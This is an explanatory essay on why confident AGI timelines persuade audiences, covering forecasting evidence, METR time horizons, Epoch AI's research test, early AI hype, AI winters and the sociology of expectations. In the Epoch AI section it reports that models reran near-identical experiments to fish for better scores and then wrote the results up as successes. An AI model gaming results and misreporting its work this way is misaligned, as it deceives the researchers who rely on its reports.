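# Why confident AGI timelines persuade audiences when the evidence is thin

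## What counts as evidence that AGI is near?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work. People have published dates for its arrival since the 1950s. In 1950, Alan Turing estimated that by 2000 a computer would fool a human questioner about 30% of the time in the conversation test now named after him. The journalist Brad Darrach wrote in 1970 that AI was just around the corner, and the philosopher Dale Jacquette called it impossible in 1987. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined a database of 257 such statements and found them "as confident as they are diverse".

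Recent forecasts place AGI much closer to the present. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, puts the central estimates of prediction markets and computing-based models in the 2030s. Language models drafted the report and researchers checked it. Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. Listeners can't tell from a date alone how its author reached it, because a detailed model and a hunch can both produce "2029".

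### Definitions, and how far they move a date

A timeline is a forecast of when a stated AI capability will arrive, given as a date or as probabilities over dates. A forecaster's median is the date by which they think arrival is as likely as not. Someone with a median of 2035 may still see a one-in-five chance of arrival before 2029 and a one-in-five chance of arrival after 2060, so the median is only part of their forecast. For a group, the median is the middle answer.

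Much of the disagreement over when AGI will arrive is about what counts as AGI. Sarma and colleagues define it as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Surveys of AI researchers usually ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the most recent large survey, which Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023, the median date for HLMI was 2047. The median for "full automation of labor", which covers every occupation instead of every task, was 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart even though the questions look nearly equivalent, since an occupation consists of tasks. According to Sarma and colleagues, a change of framing can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

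The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses narrower targets. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which an AI company would rather have only its automated researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. All of them think this will probably happen in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The group puts the two milestones close together because it expects automated researchers to speed up later progress. Someone who doubts that speedup could accept the 2027 date for automated researchers and still put the broader milestone decades later.

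The singularity is a further step, a supposed point at which machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence and change becomes too fast to predict. Machines could match people at every desk job without causing it.

### Unsupported, false, overconfident, insincere

Someone who distrusts an AGI date may have any of four complaints in mind, and they need different evidence.

A claim lacks evidence when the person making it has no good grounds for it. Someone who guessed in 1995 that AGI would arrive in 2027 had no good grounds, but the guess could still turn out to be true. A predicted date is false if AGI doesn't arrive then, which nobody can establish until the year has passed or AGI has arrived early. A forecaster is overconfident when they state a higher probability than the evidence supports. If they say 95% when the evidence supports 40%, they are overconfident even if the event occurs,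 and a single outcome rarely exposes the error because events with a 40% chance happen often. A claim is insincere when the speaker doesn't believe it, so an executive who privately doubts the date he gives investors is insincere even if the date is right.

A critic who finds that a forecaster has a financial motive has raised a question about the forecaster's sincerity, or perhaps bias, but hasn't addressed the forecast itself. Sincerity doesn't support a forecast much either, since many people have sincerely believed dates for which they had no grounds.

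### What each kind of ground would need

Armstrong and Sotala sorted the grounds forecasters offer into causal models, extrapolated trends, comparisons with similar cases, philosophical arguments, and the authority of experts or non-experts. Each could in principle support a date for AGI, but the requirements are hard to meet.

A causal model works forward from known facts through known mechanisms, as a physicist does with momentum and energy. To build one for AGI, forecasters would have to explain what produces general intelligence in a machine and how much of it is needed, then forecast when developers will have enough. There is no agreed explanation. Forecasters who build such models anyway at least expose their assumptions, so others can vary the inputs and see whether the predicted date still holds.

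Forecasters can extrapolate a trend without knowing the mechanism. The standard example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. To get from a trend to an AGI date, a forecaster needs a long and steady series, some reason to expect it to continue, and a point on the measured scale at which AGI arrives. Forecasters often neglect the last of these. Armstrong and Sotala describe a family of "Moore's law hence AI" predictions, in which forecasters took some property of the human brain, such as its operations per second, and used the trend to find the year when computers would match it. But computers can reach that level without anyone knowing what program to run on them.

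They also proposed testing a trend that has no known mechanism by imagining that history had gone slightly differently in some respect the model ignores, and asking whether the trend would have survived. Moore's law did well because it seemed to need little more than a market economy and no great catastrophe. The economist Robin Hanson's argument that the spacing of past technological revolutions implies another one soon did badly, because it clashed with many plausible beliefs about how those revolutions came about.

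Forecasts based on comparisons with other technologies depend on which technologies the forecaster chooses. The inventor Ray Kurzweil noted that transistor counts, disk sizes and pixels per dollar had all grown exponentially, and he grouped AI with them. A sceptic can group AI with technologies that people kept predicting were thirty years away for sixty years. Unless a forecaster can show why AI belongs in one group rather than the other, the comparison only reflects what the forecaster already assumed.

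Philosophical arguments mostly concern whether AGI is possible, not when it will arrive. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that no machine could recognise the truth of a certain self-referring mathematical statement about itself, and that this ruled out AI. If sound, his argument would support the prediction that AGI will never arrive. Armstrong and Sotala suggest a weaker version that someone could check, that self-reference will cause problems programmers will have to deal with. This version is more likely to be true, but it doesn't imply any date for AGI.

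When a prediction has no further argument behind it, listeners can still fall back on the speaker's authority. Relying on an expert's date makes sense if their expertise includes predicting dates, and the best sign of that is a record of unambiguous predictions that came true. For non-experts, Armstrong and Sotala suggest ignoring who is speaking and asking whether the same prediction would be convincing if it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury. They included chief executives among the people whose eminence should count for nothing on AI, which was fair in 2012. But the head of an AI company in 2026 has real information from seeing unreleased models, though outsiders can't inspect it.

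Actual forecasts mix these grounds, which can make it hard to tell which one a forecast mainly relies on. Kurzweil's "Law of Time and Chaos" combines a comparison between evolution and computing, a causal model, and Moore's law. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the main evidence for the law's accuracy is Kurzweil's own expertise.

### Steady work and new insight

Whether anyone can predict when AGI will arrive depends partly on what kind of progress it still requires. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which is progress that comes from money and hard work, from insight, which requires an idea nobody has had yet. People estimate how long grind will take fairly well. For example, video game release dates slip, but seldom by absurd amounts, even though making a game takes a lot of creative work.

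Progress that depends on insight is harder to predict than progress that depends on steady work. Mathematicians, for example, have seldom tried to say when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers. AGI seems even harder to forecast, because the Riemann hypothesis is at least clearly stated, while nobody can list the insights that AGI might require. A forecast based on steady work therefore counts as evidence only if its author has also shown that steady work is enough to reach AGI.

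Armstrong and Sotala thought few forecasters had shown that AGI could be built without new insights. Their main exception was work on whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and simulating it on a computer. They added that the need for insight would matter less if any one of several ideas could lead to AGI, but a forecaster would need good reason to assume this.

### Why experts should be expected to do badly

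Someone can know a great deal about AI and still be bad at predicting when AGI will arrive. Armstrong and Sotala used psychologists' research into expert judgement to list the features of a task that go with good or poor performance. Experts do well when problems repeat, when the things they judge are stable, when they can break a problem into parts and analyse it objectively, and above all when they soon find out whether they were right. The arrival of AGI is a single event involving a machine that nobody has seen. The only feature Armstrong and Sotala found clearly in the forecaster's favour was that people expect and allow some error.

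Expert judgement about AGI timelines suffers most from a lack of feedback. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain learns the result the next day, and after a thousand days has had many chances to correct a bad habit. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2040 learns the result only once, possibly many years later. In the meantime the researcher gains experience and perhaps confidence, but nothing corrects their judgement. Disagreement between experts is another reason for doubt, because if people with the same training reach opposite conclusions, the training can't be what produced them. The 95 dated predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's database fitted the expectation that expert judgement would be poor here.

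They also named remedies, such as splitting the problem up, building an explicit model, and making interim predictions that can soon be checked. In 2026, Sarma and colleagues found that the field still lacked the resolved forecasts needed to judge anyone's calibration, or how well a forecaster's stated confidence matches how often they are right. But interim feedback has begun to arrive. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. If METR is right, their forecasts were too cautious, even though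 the group is well known for predicting early dates.

### METR's time horizons

The most influential trend in late 2026 is also METR's, and it tracks AI time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length here means how long a skilled person needs for the task, not how long the AI works. When agents succeed at a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people.

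METR's staff pay professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and time the successful attempts. They run each AI on the same tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures. As Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set it out, the original curve has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · log₂(t)

where p is the AI's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and a and b are numbers fitted for that AI. At p = ½ the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is t = 2^(a/b). Demanding 80% success gives a shorter horizon from the same curve. GPT-4, from 2023, comes out at about four minutes.

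By March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure depends on new, longer tasks; METR had warned since May that its older set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

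This is much better evidence than most past forecasters had. It is largely public, other people can recompute it, and it is about what machines do, whereas earlier forecasters had only transistor counts.

### From the trend to a date

Suppose a forecaster decides that AGI arrives when an AI can complete, with a 50% success rate, a task that takes a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. Going from 27-hour tasks to 2,000-hour tasks takes 6.2 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes 22 months, which puts the forecaster's date in autumn 2028.

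The forecast date depends on the period over which the trend is measured. In its January update, METR (2026) gave a doubling time of 196.5 days for the whole series and 130.8 days for the data from 2023 onwards. Those rates would move the date to spring 2030 and early 2029 respectively. Errors in the horizons themselves have a smaller effect. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which shifts the date by just over four months.

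If the exponential trend holds, the arbitrary choice of a working year as the threshold has a limited effect on the forecast. A threshold of one working month gives September 2027, and one of 80,000 hours, a whole career, gives May 2030. The forecast depends more on whether the trend stays exponential and whether the tasks are the right ones to measure.

Nguyen and Fithian did not challenge the exponential growth, but they found that multiplying the human time for a task by a given factor does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty barely rises between two and thirty minutes, so the step from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly evenly with each doubling. It is unknown whether this continues at a thousand hours, because none of the 228 tasks they analysed is that long. For 29% of the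 tasks, the human time was an expert's figure because no valid measurement existed.

The choice of tasks is the more serious problem. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. The human times are for newcomers without background knowledge, and an experienced employee would be faster. The tasks come from a few technical fields, and METR expects horizons to vary greatly between fields. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, likewise found recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically, which makes training easiest.

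METR's November tests included some work of the other sort. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's reporting, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

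Figures from inside companies point to a similar gap. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), as reported by Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the company's agents complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help and fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference (running trained models). The agents therefore succeed about half the time on tasks of about three hours, roughly a ninth of METR's 27 hours. The technology writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, made the comparison at 80% success and found larger gaps. Horizons inferred from benchmark scores were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

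If both trends grew at METR's rate, a 41-fold gap would delay any given threshold by about nineteen months, which would hardly refute short timelines. Naam's more damaging claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly from June to October. That is a short period, and the 80% standard is harsh on messy work, because no agent can meet it if more than a fifth of real requests are impossible as stated. Still, the growth rate on real work would decide the matter, and so far there are only a few months of data on it.

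Lifland and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by extrapolating measures of AI's contribution to research. Their methods put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. METR's report on Anthropic influenced them most, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the ground that it could accelerate other developers. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. So for outsiders, the strongest argument for 2027 depends to a considerable degree on authority.

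Even if AI research is automated, a singularity may not follow. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) moved strongly towards shorter timelines for automated AI research, but only moderately towards runaway progress afterwards. Even unlimited automated researchers would need computing power for their experiments, and a shortage could hold them back.

### Epoch AI's test of invention

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's attempt to test AI research ability directly. Its researchers chose a training method that people had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They gave two AI models that had never seen the paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of processor time each and no internet access, and asked them to invent a method that would beat a strong existing one. The models had to find the idea, write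 the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but this fell to 15% after adjusting for how much its technique slowed training. Sol also seemed to have copied older methods. Fable 5 made no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, "purely to fish for better checkpoints" in Fable 5's words, and then wrote up the results as though they had succeeded. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, two newer models whose training data probably included the paper, still fell short of its result, which suggests that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck as well as coming up with them.

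Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but also that progress has been exceptionally fast. A forecaster needs both findings. The test covers one invention and measures AI's ability at one point in time, but predicting a date requires a rate of progress. A score of 15% in October 2026 is about as consistent with a score of 100% in 2027 as with a long plateau. Epoch AI plans to repeat and expand the test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's general capability index, on tasks from the organisation's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee.

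## How do hype cycles carry claims further than their evidence?

Forecasters in the 1950s and 1960s could also point to working programs. They misjudged how far those programs were from general intelligence, and later writers often repeated their dates but left out the conditions.

### Herbert Simon's predictions

On November 14, 1957, Herbert Simon gave a talk to operations researchers in Pittsburgh that he had written with Allen Newell. Both men were among the founders of AI research. The talk was published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. He also predicted that computers would write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs or qualitative statements.

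The evidence he gave was thin by his own account. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes it at length. He said he could not present the detailed evidence, and he warned that successful programs of this kind were "still very few". One had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. Another, which he had written with Newell and J. C. Shaw, proved theorems. One computer played decent checkers, several played rudimentary chess, and a machine at the University of Illinois composed music.

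All of this was real, but Simon could not tell from it how much harder it would be to get from basic chess to beating a world champion. That took until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov using far more computing power than anyone had in 1957.

Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed early AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found two likely reasons for their optimism. Some of the first AI researchers believed that great chess required the core of human intelligence, so a champion program would be close to general intelligence. They also expected to learn fairly soon how the human mind works. The belief about chess proved wrong when Deep Blue beat Kasparov but could do almost nothing else.

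In the 1957 talk, Simon said that machines would handle the whole range of human problems "in a visible future", but he put no date on general intelligence. His better-known forecast is that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* dates this forecast to 1965, as many accounts do, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960.

Simon wrote that line while discussing comparative advantage, the economic principle that each kind of work goes to whoever gives up least by doing it. He expected people to keep jobs on rough ground, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and some problem solving and face-to-face service. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, which requires machines to be cheaper than people at every task. But the context softens Simon's forecast about jobs more than his forecast about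 ability. He wrongly predicted that machines would be technically able to do any human work by about 1980.

### The perceptron

In July 1958, the US Navy showed reporters the perceptron, a learning system that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had designed. It ran on an IBM 704 computer and learned to tell left from right after fifty attempts. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected a computer that could "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence", although the demonstration had no bearing on walking or consciousness.

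The perceptron was an early neural network, a system of simple connected units that adjusts its connections as it sees examples. In 1963, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought this research was important in the long run but expected few spectacular results from it for a decade or two. The simulated networks of the time had a few thousand cells at most, and he pointed out that nobody would have known how to connect billions of cells, as the brain does.

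In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks had certain limits. According to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose textbook history Muehlhauser cites, research money for neural networks soon "dwindled to almost nothing". Today's language models are neural networks, so the funders who gave up on the approach after 1969 went well beyond the evidence, as the reporters of 1958 had.

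### The forecast that Minsky disowned

The most notorious forecast of the period appeared in the November 1970 *Life* article mentioned earlier. Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, which would then teach itself to genius level within months. Popular Science attributes the three-to-eight-year estimate to Minsky without mentioning that he denied it.

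Minsky's denial was vehement. Two historians of AI, Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier, report that he wrote a rebuttal when the article came out, though Muehlhauser was still looking for a copy in 2016. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said many of the quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also gave Alan Turing's first name as Ronald. He wrote that the robot Shakey could travel about the moon for months without instructions from Earth, but according to Crevier, it could barely get down a straight corridor.

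Minsky may still have said it. He later claimed to have shared McCarthy's view at the time, that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but the earliest source Muehlhauser found for Minsky endorsing this is from 1981. Minsky was certainly an optimist, and in 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. That quote is a better example of his overconfidence because he published it himself.

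Darrach also reported disagreement, which most retellings leave out. Other AI researchers told him that Minsky's timetable was wishful and that they would need about fifteen years. Many computer scientists, mostly hardware engineers, thought talk of autonomous computers was hoopla.

### How common was the optimism?

Muehlhauser places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, but he found that the vast majority of early AI publications gave no indication of how soon their authors expected human-level machines. The earliest survey he knows of dates from 1972, when Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field. About 27% expected computers with adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected them to take longer. Opinion may have been more optimistic in 1960, before the early disappointments, but nearly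 three-quarters of the specialists Michie surveyed were more cautious than the forecasts people now quote from the period.

The written record probably makes the field look more optimistic than it was because of selection bias. Researchers who expected human-level AI soon had something to announce, so their views were more likely to be recorded than those of researchers who had no idea when it would arrive. Only five of the 65 individual forecasts in a collection that Muehlhauser examined came from the earliest AI scientists before 1971. Some optimists also changed their minds quickly. In 1962, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would begin designing ever better machines in 1978. By 1970, he expected a machine far beyond human intellect in about 1994, give or take ten years.

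The optimists didn't persuade everyone. At a panel discussion in 1961, John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, described the limits of existing programs while admitting that he was no expert on computers. John McCarthy, one of AI's founders, told him that his general picture was "almost completely false". Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted" and answered McCarthy point by point. Minsky then offered a bet that the IBM 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, and Pierce asked whether he would live long enough to collect. Minsky also thought it possible, though he doubted it, that the 704 could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas if it had more memory. A Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is 2.9 million times faster than the 704.

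Muehlhauser thinks that if he had studied AI for less than 15 hours at the time, mostly by talking to people like Simon and Minsky, he might well have been swept up in the hype. With more than 40 hours, he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce, especially after 1965, when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique of AI that Muehlhauser considers largely correct. He made this guess knowing how things turned out, but the Pierce exchange gives it some support, since an outsider who had looked into the subject found plenty to object to before the forecasts failed.

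### The AI winters

Governments withdrew their money in stages. In 1966, an American advisory committee found that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none was about to. The US government then cancelled all its funding for machine translation. The British government ended support for AI research at all but two universities on the basis of a 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill. The American defence research agency, DARPA, cut its AI spending around the same time, after a change in the law directed it towards work with a defined mission.

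People now call this the first AI winter, though historians disagree about how severe it was. Nils Nilsson, an early AI researcher, describes 1975 to 1985 as boom years in which the promise of useful applications kept overall funding up. There is more agreement that by the mid-1970s most researchers had realised how difficult human-level AI would be and had become careful about predicting it. Muehlhauser's collection contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated from computing power.

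A second boom came anyway, and hardly anyone involved was promising AGI. It centered on expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow problem. One of them configured computer orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984, near the top of this boom, at a panel where senior scientists warned that inflated expectations could end in disaster. Another winter followed. Since investment in AI can rise and collapse with AGI barely under discussion, a collapse is weak evidence about whether AGI is near.

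### Gartner's hype cycle

The consultancy Gartner has turned this pattern of boom and bust into a general curve of expectations over time. A breakthrough or public demonstration triggers interest in a technology. Expectations then climb to the "Peak of Inflated Expectations", where use is growing but there is still more hype than proof. In the "Trough of Disillusionment", early adopters report poor performance and low returns. On the "Slope of Enlightenment", some users begin to see benefits and others learn from them, and on the "Plateau of Productivity" the technology becomes mainstream. In *The 2025 Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence Goes Beyond GenAI* (2025), Gartner says it produces more than 130 of these charts a year, covering over 1,900 innovations.

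Technologists often find the hype cycle curve reassuring. If every important technology passes through a trough, they can read a slump in AI as a stage on the way to success. That inference holds only if technologies that enter the trough usually recover.

Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's databases for the pattern and found inconsistencies in its reports. They suggested studying peaks, disappointments and recoveries within existing models of how technologies develop, without necessarily keeping Gartner's curve. The Economist (2024), in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, extended earlier work by the investor Michael Mullany. It traced technologies over time using its own data and decades of Gartner's placements on the curve. Perhaps a fifth went all the way from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread use. About six in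 ten of those that fell into the trough never recovered.

Together, the two estimates imply that only about half of technologies enter the trough. Cloud computing grew without a bust, and solar power seems to be doing the same. Excitement about carbon nanotubes faded and hasn't returned.

These figures are rough. Gartner's analysts decide where each technology sits on the curve, so anyone who tests the curve with their placements relies on people who already assume it. The technology critic David Gerard notes that some technologies vanish from later charts, and that the smartphone appeared on the slope in 2006 without ever having been shown at the peak. A technology that vanishes may have failed, or it may have become too ordinary to list. Gerard quotes Mullany's conclusion that the median technology doesn't follow the curve, and that people think it does because they misremember how technologies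 emerged.

The curve is also a poor tool for forecasting AGI because buyers can be disappointed with a technology while its capabilities are growing very fast, and the curve records only the disappointment. According to SpotlightAR's *Key findings from the Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025), a summary on a vendor's site, Gartner put generative AI in the trough that year, partly because companies were struggling to prove its business value. Yet the time horizons that METR measures kept lengthening.

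### How promises become obligations

Gartner's curve describes expectations rising and falling but doesn't explain why researchers and companies inflate them. Sociologists of science have worked on this since at least the 1990s, in a field called the sociology of expectations. Harro van Lente, one of its main figures, co-wrote *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (2006) with Borup, Brown and colleagues. The field's central claim is that a promise about the future changes what people do now. *Promises, promises, promises* (Making Science Public, 2017) quotes one of the field's founding articles, which describes expectations as "performative" because they attract the allies that a new technology needs.

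Brown and Michael (2003) explain in *A Sociology of Expectations* that Van Lente treats a technological promise as something like an unwritten contract. Suppose a laboratory tells a funding agency that its research could lead to machines that translate Russian. If the agency agrees to pay, translation becomes the purpose of the grant, and the laboratory has to show progress towards it. Other laboratories applying to the same agency now have to promise at least as much, and one that promises only to study grammar may get nothing. Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, described something like this in 1982. He recalled that when funding was hard to get, AI researchers had become "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration".

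Governments can also draw each other into a hype cycle. In 1981, Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The United States responded with a research consortium to keep its industry competitive, and Britain restored the funding it had cut after Lighthill's report. Governments could act without being confident that Japan would succeed, as long as they thought success was possible and being left behind would be expensive.

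Brown and Michael claim more broadly that fiercer competition pushes promises further into the future, because rivals' promises already crowd the near term. This is plausible, but they took it from social theory and did not measure it. Their own evidence came from interviews and focus groups about transplanting animal organs into people.

Once budgets and careers depend on a promise, doubting it becomes risky. If a researcher says publicly that the goal is fifty years off, colleagues may lose their grants, and perhaps the researcher will too. But failed promises also do damage. Brown and Michael note that innovators need to inflate a field's promise and also need to step in when the rhetoric starts to threaten reputations and investment, as the AI researchers did at their 1984 panel. The timing makes this hard to manage. Joly and Le Renard (2021), in *The past futures of techno-scientific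 promises*, point out that promises can take decades to fulfil, and usually take longer than people expected, so audiences who were oversold at the start have plenty of time to become disappointed.

The Expectations Network, which scholars in this field set up in 2002, holds that early hype is often vastly out of proportion to eventual outcomes. This is a reason to discount promises in general, but it can't settle any particular case, because the promoters of a technology that works also need money, allies and rivals, and make promises to get them.

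### Deep hype

If disappointment normally ends a boom, the boom around AGI has lasted surprisingly long. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, explains this by distinguishing ordinary hype, which is short-lived and attaches to a particular product or breakthrough, from "deep hype", which promises to transform civilisation at some undefined point in the future. Because that promise is almost impossible to check in the present, investors and journalists can stay interested for much longer.

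He lists nine kinds of uncertainty that keep the promise open. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its consequences, including its effects on the economy and on human survival. Each gives promoters some room to adjust their claims. When a product disappoints, they can say it was never supposed to be AGI, and when a date passes, they can move it. A company that promises better insulin can't do this, because everyone knows what insulin is for.

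In his view, warnings of human extinction help sustain the hype as much as promises of abundance do, since both make AGI seem inevitable and urgent. He points out that in April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, the largest private tech funding round at the time, even though there was no agreement on what AGI meant.

Simon's 1957 talk gives this some support. His chess prediction had a deadline and a clear test, and it failed in public. His claim that machines would match the range of the human mind "in a visible future" had neither, so nobody can say when it became false.

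But the paper is theoretical. Belsunces Gonçalves interprets statements from prominent people. His argument depends on vague promises holding investors' attention longer than precise ones, but he doesn't test this, for example by comparing companies that published dated milestones with companies that didn't. He also treats the feasibility of AGI as disputed in some places and elsewhere states outright that it isn't technically feasible. If AGI is infeasible, promises of it are hype, but he would have to show the infeasibility separately. And because he counts optimism, fear and delay all as fuel for deep hype, it is difficult to think of a public statement about AGI that would count against him. A better test would be whether investors leave quickly if measured progress stalls for a year or two, which would show that the vagueness of the promise hadn't protected it.

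He also wrote before most of the progress described in the last section. "Nearly impossible to verify" fairly describes promises to end scarcity or colonise the galaxy, but not claims that AI will soon automate research. METR can report if time horizons stop growing, and models can fail Epoch AI's test of invention. Lifland and colleagues and several of the company leaders whom Belsunces Gonçalves quotes have also named years in their forecasts.

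His observation that AGI gains credibility from the visible progress of generative AI still stands. A speaker can begin with a measured result on programming tasks and finish by predicting the end of scarcity, and listeners may not notice where the measurements stopped. In 1957, Simon's audience heard about a program that played decent checkers and then about machines that would match the human mind. Better measurements since then have strengthened the starting point, but each further claim still needs its own evidence.

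### What investment shows

Defenders of bold forecasts can reply that expectations are partly self-fulfilling. Investors who believe that AGI is near pay for computing power and staff, which produce progress that might not otherwise have happened. Sometimes this happens even when the investors lose their money. The Economist recounts that a bubble in railway shares burst in nineteenth-century Britain, but the companies used the capital they had raised to build the track. During the dot-com boom, telecoms firms likewise laid fibre-optic cable that later carried internet traffic.

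The argument has more force for AI now than it did in the 1960s. OpenAI researchers reported in 2020 that language models improve as they get larger, so a company with more money can buy some improvement fairly directly. Simon and Minsky could raise expectations, but no budget could have bought them a computer three million times faster than the IBM 704, and they had to wait decades for the hardware.

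Belief can bring AGI closer, though, only if AGI depends on things that money can buy. If it also needs ideas that nobody has had, as Armstrong and Sotala thought likely, money can pay for more people to look for them, but there is no guarantee of when they will succeed. Investors funded expert systems in the 1980s too, and that didn't produce AGI. Brown and Michael point out more generally that describing a future doesn't ensure that it will happen.

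The size of an investment doesn't show how likely the investors think AGI is, either. Suppose a fund puts $1 billion into an AI company. It thinks there is a 5% chance that the company will build AGI, which would make its stake worth $50 billion, and it expects to lose everything otherwise. The stake's expected value is $2.5 billion, so the investment looks excellent even though the fund is 95% sure it won't pay off. Other investors may care only about revenue from existing products. A record funding round is good evidence that somebody believes in a company's prospects, but it bears on the date of AGI only indirectly, through any private information the investors had and the computing power the money buys.

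## Where did the 2045 and 2050 singularity dates come from?

Simon had no way to measure how far his programs were from general intelligence. By the 1990s, some forecasters thought they could measure that distance by estimating how much computation the human brain performs and working out when computers would match it. This method led to 2045, the best-known date for the singularity. The other familiar date, 2050, comes more from a company anniversary and surveys of researchers.

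Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who gave the singularity its name, predicted an earlier date than 2045 or 2050. He wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Wood (2008), in *Anticipating the singularity*, notes that this meant 2023, and that Vinge said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

### Moravec's estimate of the brain

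The roboticist Hans Moravec began with the retina because programmers had already written software that detects edges and motion roughly as the retina does. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) estimated that this work takes 1,000 MIPS, or a billion computer instructions per second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. The retina figure has some evidence behind it, but the multiplication assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per gram as the retina, and that somebody will know how to program a computer to do the same work.

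Moravec thought chess supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue's chips did the work of a 3 million MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of that estimate, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and if Deep Blue had needed ten times the power, an efficiency of one third might have seemed plausible too.

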